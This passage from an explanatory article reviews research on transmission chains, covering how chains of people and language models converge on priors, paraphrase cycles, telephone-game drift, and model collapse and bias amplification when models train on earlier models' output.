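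Another 320 people each chose one answer after reading a recommendation from an imaginary friend who follows Australian politics closely but has had several drinks. The researchers picked the recommended name at random. About 60% of the Americans followed the advice, while 58% of the Australians chose Turnbull, whatever the friend said.

The researchers then used these answers to simulate chains, repeatedly drawing someone who had received the previous person's answer as advice. In a chain of only Americans, Brown got 42% of the answers and Turnbull 30%. Turnbull became the most common answer when only 10% to 20% of the people in the chain were Australian. In a chain that was 90% Australian, even the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time.

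No participant passed an answer to another, but this matters little if people respond only to the advice in front of them. The Americans' own endpoint is harder to interpret, since they had given Brown only 23% when asked directly. They were right to defer to people who knew more. Here confidence came with knowledge, but *w* would be just as high for people who were confident without good reason.

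The results complicate the use of chains to measure what people expect, because a chain that passes through many people may mainly reflect the expectations of the most stubborn ones. The amoeba and rhythm experiments avoid this problem because each chain stayed with a single person.

### Hearing several teachers

Learners can also differ in whom they hear. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, gave everyone the same prior but let each learner hear several people. In his basic model, each member of a very large population speaks one of two languages, A or B, and learners start with a prior of 60% on A. Each learner hears three utterances, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and then samples one language. One utterance in twenty is a mistake.

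If all three utterances came from one speaker, A would end up with its prior share of 60%. With separate speakers, one language takes over, and which one depends on the starting point. A's share grows to 98% if more than 44.65% of the population speaks it at first, and shrinks to about 3% if fewer do.

This happens because the learners assume that everything they hear comes from a single language. If two utterances fit A and one fits B, the learner treats the third as a mistake. Since mistakes are rare, the data are 19 times as probable under A as under B, and the learner's probability for A rises to 97%, although only two thirds of the utterances fit A. If two utterances fit B instead, the probability of A drops to 7%. Each generation therefore exaggerates the majority it hears, until hardly anyone speaks the other language.

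When both languages start with half of the population, these are the final shares of A:

| Prior on A | 1 utterance | 2 utterances | 3 utterances | 5 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

With three or more utterances, the strength of the prior hardly matters. Smith found that two teachers are enough for one language to take over. In a larger model with 27 languages, some languages with a fairly high prior probability became rarer than those with the lowest, because they competed with a similar language that had already taken over. An observer who saw only such an outcome could not even rank the languages by prior probability.

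The prior can regain its influence if learners expect to hear more than one language. Ferdinand and Zuidema note that the original proof would apply if learners had a separate hypothesis for every combination of languages their teachers might speak. In *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers* (2010), David Burkett and Thomas Griffiths similarly let learners acquire several languages at once. When the learners expected strongly enough that people around them spoke different languages, the prior again had the effects seen in simple chains. Such a learner can infer from two utterances of A and one of B that both languages are in use, and has no reason to dismiss the B utterance as a mistake.

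### Mixed populations of language models

Experiments with language models suggest that a learner can be influential without preferring any particular answer. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues had groups of 24 agents agree on one of several meaningless labels. In each round, one agent said a label and another added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. Each group mixed stronger and weaker models, and each model's memory started full of its own label.

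In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models took part, the larger one's label won 67% to 83% of trials, depending on the family. Among three models of about the same size from different families, the shares were 39%, 36% and 25%, which is close to chance. Minegishi and colleagues argue that larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, so other models' labels change their output less. They estimated this tendency from the same trials it is meant to explain, but the result fits the general pattern that learners gain influence by changing less in response to others.

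Agents that never change their minds can shift the others' views a lot. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 copies of a Llama model discuss political questions for ten rounds, with views scored from −2 to 2. In some runs, several copies always held the most extreme view in favour. On AI safety regulation, the other agents moved 0.02 points towards that view with no fixed agents, 0.68 with four and 1.49 with ten. On vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change, they moved about 0.7 points even without fixed agents, so part of the shift on those topics came from the model's own leanings.

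A standard mathematical model of opinion change predicted a shift of only 0.47 points with ten fixed agents. But the model's simulated people always give half the weight to their original opinion, while the Llama agents saw only their opinion from the previous round. People with no lasting opinion of their own have a *w* of zero in the weighted average above, so even one person who never changes their opinion would eventually win everyone over.

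### Who hears whom

The effect of stubborn learners also depends on who listens to them. The table below shows the long-run share of A under different patterns of listening in a large population where half the learners are open-minded, with a 60% prior on A, and half are convinced, with a 1% prior on A. Each learner sees one teacher respond to five animals.

| Whom learners hear | Open-minded | Convinced | Everyone |
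|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own kind | 60% | 1% | 30.5% |
| Their own kind nine times in ten | 36% | 7% | 22% |
| Either kind at random | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| Only the other kind | 17% | 12% | 15% |

The population ends at the simple average of its priors only when the two groups never hear each other. Even a little contact shifts the open-minded group substantially. People can also choose whom to trust. In early work that Navarro and colleagues mention, simulated learners with that choice often split into echo chambers whose members communicated only with each other.

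Who learns from whom also affects how long a population preserves information from its source. Chazelle and Wang studied learners who pass on a quantity that can take any value. To preserve the original value in a plain chain, the amount of data per learner has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of learners. If learners pick their teachers at random, it only has to grow roughly with the logarithm of that number. When everyone who came earlier is equally likely to be the teacher, the millionth learner is on average about 14 steps from the source.

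Early influence can last even longer in a group whose members keep talking to each other. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a biased agent in a hiring panel of language models affected the final outcome far more in early rounds than in later ones, and that much of the bias remained long after the researchers removed the agent. The outcome in such a group can depend on who spoke first as well as on who was hardest to persuade.

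## Do chains of language models reveal the models' priors?

When a chain is made up of different people, the most stubborn can determine where it ends. A chain of language models avoids this problem if the same model responds at every step. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, and it starts each conversation with no memory of the others. The learners are therefore identical, as the convergence theorem requires. If they also behave like Bayesian samplers, the chain should end at the model's prior.

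### Learning from a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text they receive, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and there is good reason to expect it to resemble Bayesian inference. In training, a model learns to predict the next word in texts from many sources. To predict well, it has to infer from the words so far what kind of source produced them.

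Suppose a model trains on records of coin flips, 90% of them from fair coins and 10% from coins with two heads. A new record begins with three heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a two-headed coin has risen from 10% to 47%, so the best prediction is a 74% chance of another head. A model that has learned to predict as well as possible will give this figure, although nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule. The mix of coins in its training data acts as its prior.

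*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops this idea mathematically and cites evidence that simplified models can make nearly optimal predictions on some simple tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large models.

But Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that real models break one of the rules such a learner must obey. If a Bayesian learner adds a flip drawn from its own predictions to the record, its next prediction should stay the same on average. In the example, the prediction has a 74% chance of rising to 82% and a 26% chance of falling to 50%, which averages 74%. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. In-context learning may still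 be close enough to Bayesian inference for some tasks. But the theorem gives no limit on how far the endpoint can move when the learners are only approximately Bayesian, and a chain of non-Bayesian learners can settle on a stable distribution that isn't any learner's prior.

### What GPT-4 expects

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If GPT-4 answered 78, the next prompt, in a new conversation, gave the man a random age between 1 and 78. For each task, the researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 1. At this setting, the model picks each word with the probability it has calculated, instead of always picking the most probable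 word as it would at 0.

Most of the tasks came from earlier experiments that used chains to measure people's expectations. Six concerned everyday quantities, such as how long cakes bake, films run and pharaohs reign. In all six, GPT-4's most common answer matched people's. The distributions differed most for the pharaohs. People overestimate their reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

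In another task, about cause and effect, GPT-4 saw how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments without a certain protein and in 16 with it, then estimated both frequencies for larger samples. The chains settled after seven or eight rounds on a result that again looked like the human one. Zhu and Griffiths had to make all these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs.

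They also checked whether the prior from the causal chains could predict new judgments by GPT-4. For proteins that activate a gene, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress a gene, the correlation was 0.79 with the chains' prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error. The prior from the chains therefore worked, but barely better than the uniform prior.

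Zhu and Griffiths also used chains to ask about future events that models often refuse to predict. They told GPT-4 when human-level AI would arrive and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then picked a new date for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer, and asked again. The median endpoint was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

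These dates are hard to interpret as priors. Suppose a model always answers that superhuman AI will come ten years after human-level AI. On average, each round halves the date's distance from 2024 and then adds ten years, so the chain settles around 2044. This date would depend only on the ten-year gap and the researchers' choice of 2024, so it would not show when the model expects human-level AI. The theorem applies only if the model assumes, as the computer does, that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI.

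### The false prior

The coin result was the strangest. GPT-4 was given ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. That prediction set the probability of heads for the next set of ten. Most chains drifted to nearly all heads or nearly all tails. If this were GPT-4's prior, it would favour coins that land on the same side almost every time. Zhu and Griffiths considered the result human-like, but they compared it to how people learn words and talk about probability. In Reali and Griffiths's experiment with coins, people's predictions usually moved towards an even split.

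In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Andrea Yaoyun Cui and Pengfei Yu offer another explanation. Suppose a model always predicts the proportion of heads it just saw, so after three heads in ten flips it predicts 30 in 100. The next ten flips are drawn at random with a 30% chance of heads, so they might include two heads or five, and the model's next prediction changes to match. Eventually all ten flips land the same way, and the chain never changes after that. The expected number of heads stays the same from step to step, so a chain that starts with three heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails.

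Such a model is a maximiser with a uniform prior. The prior doesn't favour biased coins, but the model's chains end as if it allowed only biased coins. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior". The chains of a sampler with the same prior would end up spread evenly over all proportions.

Setting the temperature to 1 makes a model sample its words, but it doesn't make the model sample hypotheses from its posterior. For example, three heads in ten flips are compatible with many different coin biases, but a model asked for the coin's percentage chance of heads can still give the answer "30" a probability of nearly 100%.

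Cui and Yu therefore propose to start chains from different values and compare the endpoints. The endpoint of a chain of samplers should not depend on the start, while that of the model above does. They tested six models, all from 2024:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Around an even split | No |
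| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low proportions of heads | No |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | All tails | No |

GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the maximiser with a uniform prior. The two Claude models ended near an even split, as people did. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. They ended there wherever they started, but Cui and Yu do not think GPT-4o believes the coins always land heads.

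GPT-4o's result points to a weakness of the test. A model that fails is probably not a sampler, but a maximiser can pass. In the example with rabbits and squirrels, chains of maximisers with a 60% prior on language A end at 95% wherever they start. Every model passed in the lifespan task, but any model that answers by a fixed rule, whatever the rule, would have passed. The computer can pick age 1 in any round, so every chain can return to the same state and the starting point eventually stops mattering.

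Short chains can also make a sampler appear to fail. The prior that Reali and Griffiths fitted to people's use of names strongly favours extreme proportions. With that prior and ten flips per round, a chain of samplers would keep 94% of its initial distance from an even split after 12 rounds, and would need about 134 rounds to lose half of it. Giving the model the same prompt many times would be a more direct test. After three heads in ten flips, a sampler with a uniform prior should choose proportions that vary around 33% with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, while a maximiser would say 30% every time.

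### Choices and probabilities instead of estimates

Some methods ask for a choice between two options instead of a number. The chain moves to whichever option the person or model chooses, and the computer then offers a new alternative. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) adapts this approach to models that process images. With people, the approach relies on probability matching. Someone who chooses picture A over picture B 80% of the time will spend 80% of a long chain at A, but someone who always chooses the picture they prefer will never leave it, even if they prefer it only slightly.

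A chain's endpoint can contain real knowledge even if it is not exactly a prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) uses chains to extract what a model has learned about how several quantities vary together. The results typically fitted the real data better than when the model generated the values one after another without revising them.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) infer models' priors without chains in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They read the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer when the question contains no evidence for any of them. For example, they showed three small models random letters and asked how far someone had shifted each letter along the alphabet to encrypt a message. All shifts were equally plausible, but every model favoured some over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured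 a shift of three, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses it.

They also asked questions about social groups without giving enough information to answer them. Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and spread the rest over answers for and against the stereotype. On religion, it mostly favoured "unknown", but the remaining probability leaned towards the stereotype.

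Cheng and colleagues estimate a model's prior essentially by averaging its answer probabilities over many uninformative questions, without assuming that the model is Bayesian. This avoids the problem of false priors. But a prior should help predict how the model responds when a question does contain evidence, and they have not yet tested whether these averages do.

### Telephone games

Other researchers have had models pass on whole texts, as Bartlett's participants did. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield found that chains of language models favoured much of the same content as chains of people, including gender stereotypes, threats, and negative and social information. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues measured where such chains end up and how strongly they drift towards that point.

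The researchers tested six models with three instructions: to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The 20 original texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. For each model and instruction, they ran five chains of 50 steps from each text. Software scored every version for toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

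One original text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times in a row, it was still a complaint, but more polite. The chain of texts inspired by it ended with a reflection on authentic relationships, and the chain of continuations ended with a loving farewell to a dead friend.

To measure attraction, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores at the beginning and end of the chains:

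final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

If *s* is 1, differences between the original texts survive in full, and if it is 0, they disappear. The strength of the attractor is therefore 1 − *s*. Its position is the score that the line leaves unchanged:

position = *I* / (1 − *s*)

Suppose *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor then has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 0.5. A text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.3 after 50 steps. If the same line holds for later steps, it reaches 0.46 after 100 and 0.49 after 150. As a check, the researchers estimated attractors from the first ten steps and compared them by eye with the results after 50, and the two agreed well.

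Attractor strength here measures how much of the difference between starting points has disappeared, not how widely the endpoints vary, so texts can still end up different when the attractor is strong. The samplers in the rabbit and squirrel example would have a strength of almost exactly 1 after 50 steps, although their chains keep switching between two languages.

Fitting a single straight line can also hide several attractors. Suppose the original texts are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and those below zero end at −0.5 while those above zero end at 0.5. The fitted line would have a slope of 0.75, which implies a weak attractor at zero, even though no chain ends there. This is a concern for the two Llama models, whose positivity scores formed two separate peaks.

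Looser instructions led to stronger attraction. "Continue" had the strongest attractors and "rephrase" the weakest, with an estimated difference of 0.22 to 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1. Because these instructions also differ in other ways, Perez and colleagues asked one model to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction again grew with the freedom to change the text, for every property measured except length. Data has a similar effect in a Bayesian chain, where a large number of examples limits the next learner in the same way that a text limits a model that must follow it closely.

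The instruction also affected where the chains ended. Texts became more positive when the models continued them or took inspiration from them than when the models rephrased them, so a model's attractor for positivity depends on the task. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and nearly all texts quickly lost any toxicity they had.

A single step can be misleading about the rest of the chain. When the models were asked to write texts inspired by the ones they were given, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic. When the two models alternated in a chain, the attractor was often between their separate attractors, as one would expect from a weighted average, but not always.

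Perez and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that language models have priors like those of people. Their results describe how texts change. A model that has learned to write politely could make every text more polite, even if it doesn't predict that people will write politely.

### Paraphrases that go back and forth

Some chains of texts never settle on a single version. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two versions, although the researchers had expected the wording to wander because most sentences have a huge number of possible paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, kept switching between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" that stops senators "dominating" the minority and a "protection" that stops them "overpowering" it.

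The researchers compared each version with the one two steps earlier and scored their similarity, where 1 means identical. On English sentences, the average scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that never changed would also score 1, but comparisons between all the versions showed that odd-numbered versions resembled each other, as did even-numbered ones.

Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B. After the model has reworded A as B, an instruction to use different wording may lead it back to A, because A may be its most likely rewording of B. Translating back and forth produced a similar pattern. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, it began to cycle through three versions.

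These cycles were hard to break. They continued when the researchers switched between four models or between differently worded instructions, and when they raised the temperature. Replacing some words with synonyms after each step lowered the similarity score only from 0.77 to 0.73, but swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

A chain that cycles does not converge to a stationary distribution, as a chain of samplers can. In a perfect two-step cycle that starts at A, every even step is at A and every odd step is at B. The chain spends half its time at each, but the probability of finding it at A alternates between 1 and 0 instead of approaching 50%. The convergence theorem therefore excludes chains that lock into a fixed cycle.

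A little randomness restores convergence, but convergence can be slow. If each version leads to the other 95% of the time and otherwise stays the same, a chain that starts at A has a 67% probability of being at A after ten steps and 34% after eleven. The probability eventually settles at 50%, but this covers only two ways of expressing one thought, so it is not the model's prior over all sentences. A chain that started with a sentence about something else would end in a different cycle.

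Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that chains behaved very differently depending on how the model chose its words. When models always chose the most probable word, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Such a chain must eventually repeat if the number of possible sentences is finite, so the notable result is how quickly this happened. When models instead picked words at random according to their probabilities, they produced many more different sentences in 50 rounds, and some chains did not repeat at all.

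This may explain why the cycles in the 2025 experiment were so stable. At each step, Wang and colleagues generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, which removed much of the randomness. When they passed on a random one instead, the cycles became weaker. So the same model can produce a chain that behaves more like a maximiser or more like a sampler, depending on how researchers select the output.

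### Newer models

Newer models also drift towards common endpoints. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very cautious to absolutely certain. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each version with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told the model at each step to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent.

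On a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, the original texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the cautious texts had become more confident and the confident ones more cautious, and the average scores of the ten groups were all close to 4.4. A small trace of the starting point remained. The gap between the five most cautious texts and the five most confident ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to a strength of roughly 0.92 on Perez and colleagues' measure.

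In another set of chains, a news article shrank from 195 words to about 50, and only about nine of its 26 facts survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Place names lasted longest, while quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader did not restore the lost facts.

There is less evidence about cycles in newer models. Geng and colleagues alternated between GPT-4o-mini and the more recent DeepSeek V4 Flash, and some sentences still recurred, although the chains did not settle on a single one. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes similar behaviour in code, where repeated attempts to improve a program can alternate between a few versions.

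Neither experiment with newer models compared its endpoints with an independent measure of the models' priors. Gemini's moderate tone could come from a prior about how confident such texts usually sound, from training that discourages exaggeration, or from the instruction to pass on only what is important. Running the same chains with different instructions would help separate these explanations, because an endpoint that changes with the instruction cannot come from the model's prior alone.

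## What happens when each model is trained on its predecessor's output?

The models in the previous chains had fixed weights and learned only from their prompts. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, which changes the weights. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeating this can lead to "model collapse". The models first lose rare material, such as unusual words, and eventually produce output that varies little and barely resembles the original text.

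Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations for all the passages, and these became the next generation's training data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.

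These generations form a transmission chain in which each model passes training data to the next. The model's architecture and the text it learned from before the chain began act as the prior. Smith, Kirby and colleagues made the connection to human culture within two months, in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse* (2024).

### How self-training can amplify a bias

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues used the theory of iterated learning to argue that repeated self-training turns slight preferences into strong ones. In their model, each learner updates on its predecessor's examples, adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior and produces new examples from it. After enough generations, the chain should settle on a peak of the prior. If people or tests reject some of the output at each step, it should settle on the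 most likely hypothesis that passes.

These learners are maximisers, so the chain loses less likely hypotheses that samplers would keep. But maximisers can still occasionally switch hypotheses, as in the rabbit and squirrel example, so the argument describes a tendency more than an exact endpoint.

In one of their experiments, Llama 2 7B wrote several answers to each question, a judge model ranked them by helpfulness, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the best answer to the worst. Over repeated rounds, the answers became much longer than those of a model without this training. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, the growth slowed and the answers stayed helpful, but a very strong preference for brevity made them less helpful. The judge may also have favored long answers, so the experiment does not show that the bias toward length came from Llama's own prior.

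### Ten generations from the same starting point

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a longer test with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The chains began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages from short prompts. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original base model on these passages to produce the next generation.

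Starting each model from the same base model gives every learner the same prior, as the convergence theorem requires. If each model had continued from its predecessor's weights, the prior would have changed along the chain, and it would have been hard to tell whether the output changed because of the training text or because of the learner.

But the restart also gives every generation what the base model learned from human writing. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found signs of this in chains of OPT-125m that restarted in the same way. After ten generations, the text still contained 59% of its original rare words, whereas chance losses alone would have left 33%. The extra words most likely came from the pretrained weights. In another of Le's tests, which used invented facts, models that inherited their predecessors' weights retained more but also gave more outdated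 answers when the facts changed.

Guo and colleagues focused on compositional structure, which they measured by comparing pairs of sentences. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the ...", for example, both describe someone giving something to someone and share a grammatical pattern. The score is the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form, so it is high when similar meanings come in similar forms. With Llama 2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With Mistral, it peaked at 0.48 and fell to 0.34.

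According to the researchers, the models first favour regular patterns because these are easier to learn. Since nothing in the chain requires the text to communicate anything, the models then drop useful distinctions, as people did in the first experiment with alien languages. Llama's vocabulary shrank by half over the ten generations.

The early rise might instead come from the models making irregular human text more regular. To test this, Guo and colleagues started other chains from artificial text with completely regular grammar. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before it fell to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 is weak evidence against that explanation, but the later fall is clear, and both kinds of starting text led to nearly the same score. The chains were probably still changing at the tenth generation, because the researchers' estimate of the speed of convergence implies that they had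 covered only about 83% of the distance to their end point.

### Which filters help?

Guo and colleagues also tested two filters that discarded 30% of the passages before the next generation saw them. One chose at random. The other used a larger Llama model to check whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary would preserve its meaning. These are the results for Llama 2:

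| | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional structure | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Correct interpretations of unfamiliar sentences | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

The random filter made no reliable difference, so the quality filter did not help merely by discarding text. A judge from a different model family worked almost as well, with a structure score of 0.47. Guo and colleagues compare the quality filter to the need to communicate in human languages. However, both judges had learned from human writing, so the filter also gave the chain an indirect source of human knowledge. The filter slowed the spread of regular verb forms but did not stop it.

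Other filters can make collapse worse. Le trained simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations without a filter, the generated text contained 20% of the original's rare words, and a random filter gave the same result. When Le kept the passages that were most probable under a model of Darwin's own writing, only 2% of the rare words survived. Favouring passages with rare words preserved 56% of those words, but the models became worse at predicting Darwin's text. A filter that selects typical text therefore removes unusual material even if its standard of what is typical comes from a human author.

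### Chance losses and the pull of the prior

Output can narrow even without bias. Suppose a model reproduces word frequencies perfectly and writes 30,000 words for its successor. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 will appear three times on average, but there is a 5% chance that it will not appear at all, in which case the successor cannot learn it. Biologists call such losses genetic drift when they happen to gene variants in a small population. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) points out that rare forms can vanish this way even though nothing selects against them.

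Drift favours no outcome. A word that makes up 2% of the text has a 2% chance of eventually replacing all the others, and its average share over many parallel chains stays at 2%. GPT-4o-mini's coin predictions behaved the same way when they ended at all heads or all tails. A prior, by contrast, pulls chains in the same direction even when they start from different points.

The loss of rare forms is poor evidence of a prior by itself, because drift is strongest among rare words (Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts, 2022). Guo and colleagues found that rhetorical questions and similar constructions disappeared from their chains long before simple statements. They take this order as support for iterated learning, but the constructions that disappeared early also tended to be rare, so drift would produce much the same order.

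The change in verbs is better evidence of a pull toward the models' priors. Regular forms replaced irregular ones in English, German and Turkish, starting with rare verbs. The models wrote "wringed" by the third generation but mostly kept "went" until the tenth. Chance alone should have made some chains less regular, but all five Llama chains ended with 85% to 89% regular forms.

Part of this pull may come from the settings used to generate the text. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words likelier, and excluded the least likely words at each step. These settings remove rare material no matter how much text a model generates. By the tenth generation, the structure score fell to 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5, compared with 0.37 at 1. An endpoint can therefore reflect the researchers' settings as well as the model's prior.

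Le tested drift by calculating how it would change the word frequencies in each chain. For the simple models trained on Darwin and on *Moby-Dick*, the calculation predicted the share of surviving rare words to within three percentage points. Neural networks depart from drift in different directions. Gilestro (2026) found in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that two text-like sequence models spread some probability over items they had never seen, which slowed collapse, but an image model concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster.

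More data per generation does not separate drift from a prior, because it slows both. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, worked this out for a family of simple statistical models whose parameters can vary continuously. When each generation writes a large amount of data, adds *m* real examples and adopts the parameters with the highest posterior, the long-run probability of parameters *θ* is proportional to

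P(*θ*)² × e<sup>−2*mD*(*θ*)</sup>

where P(*θ*) is the prior and *D*(*θ*) measures how far a model with those parameters is from the true source. Without real examples, the chain ends at the square of the prior. If the prior makes one setting twice as probable as another, the chain visits it four times as often, while samplers would visit it only twice as often. The formula does not include the amount of data that the models write, which affects only how long the chain takes.

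If the learners have no prior preference and see no real examples, the formula gives no stable distribution, and the chain drifts until it reaches a state it can't leave. Jangjoo and colleagues conclude that such learners amplify accidental features of their starting data, while a prior brings out the learner's biases. They caution that large neural networks may behave differently, because these networks have far more parameters than the classical theory assumes.

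A chain can also become more biased without collapsing. Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own output and found that its continuations increasingly leaned to the political right. The shift continued even when measures such as keeping old data reduced collapse. The shift and the collapse involved different sets of neurons, which suggests they have different causes.

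### How much human data is enough?

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a single real example per generation can prevent collapse. It stops the chain from getting stuck but does not make it accurate. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and each learner estimates this figure from many flips simulated by its predecessor and a few real ones. By the paper's formula, one real flip per generation keeps the estimates centred on 30%, but with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Ten real flips reduce this to 10 points, and a hundred reduce it to 3.

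Gilestro reaches a similar conclusion about diversity, which he measures by the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. When real examples are a small minority of the training data, the share of the original diversity that survives is about

2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, regardless of how much model-written data is mixed in. Preserving rare items takes far more real data, since even 10,000 new real examples per generation have only a 63% chance of including something that occurs once in 10,000 examples. Real data also protect only the topics they cover. In one simulation, taking all the real examples from one of ten topics saved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them over all ten saved 7%.

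Le measured the effect of fresh human text on the survival of rare words:

| Fresh human text in each generation | Simple model of Darwin, after 12 generations | OPT-125m, after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

In the Darwin chains, the fresh 10% contained only 15% of the rare words. The rest of the 49% came from the inherited text, which preserved words that earlier generations had received. Inherited examples were much less useful to Beppu and Griffiths's learners, who applied their prior again at every step. Le's simple models mostly reproduce the frequencies they see. When they kept all the earlier text, including the original, they lost none of the rare words.

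Researchers disagree about how much human data is enough, partly because they use different standards. A chain can avoid total collapse and still fall short of what its models could have learned from human data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and an objection that many catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic training setups. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a small fixed share of real data is not enough and that earlier work underestimated the amount needed. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that no AI system in public use has collapsed from training on model output.

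Developers also need to know which text humans wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the usual remedies assume developers control the training loop, know which model wrote the text, or have labels for it. With text from the web, often none of these conditions holds.

Even a perfect copy can become false if the world changes. Suppose each generation learns a random 10% of all facts afresh and copies the rest without error, while 5% of facts change between generations. Le's equations imply that the share of correct answers settles at 69%. Human text also becomes scarcer if people ask a language model instead of doing their own research. Le models this process too. As the answers improve, more people ask and fewer supply new knowledge, so the language model's reliability settles where asking it is as worthwhile as doing the research.

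## Where do chains end when what is passed on is a value?

Parents teach their children which acts are wrong, so values can pass along chains as stories and languages do. Researchers can ask whether the endpoint of such a chain depends on its starting value, on the learners or on their instructions. But they can't score the endpoint against an agreed answer, as they can when learners look for a hidden rule or design a virtual arrowhead.

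### Manners that lasted

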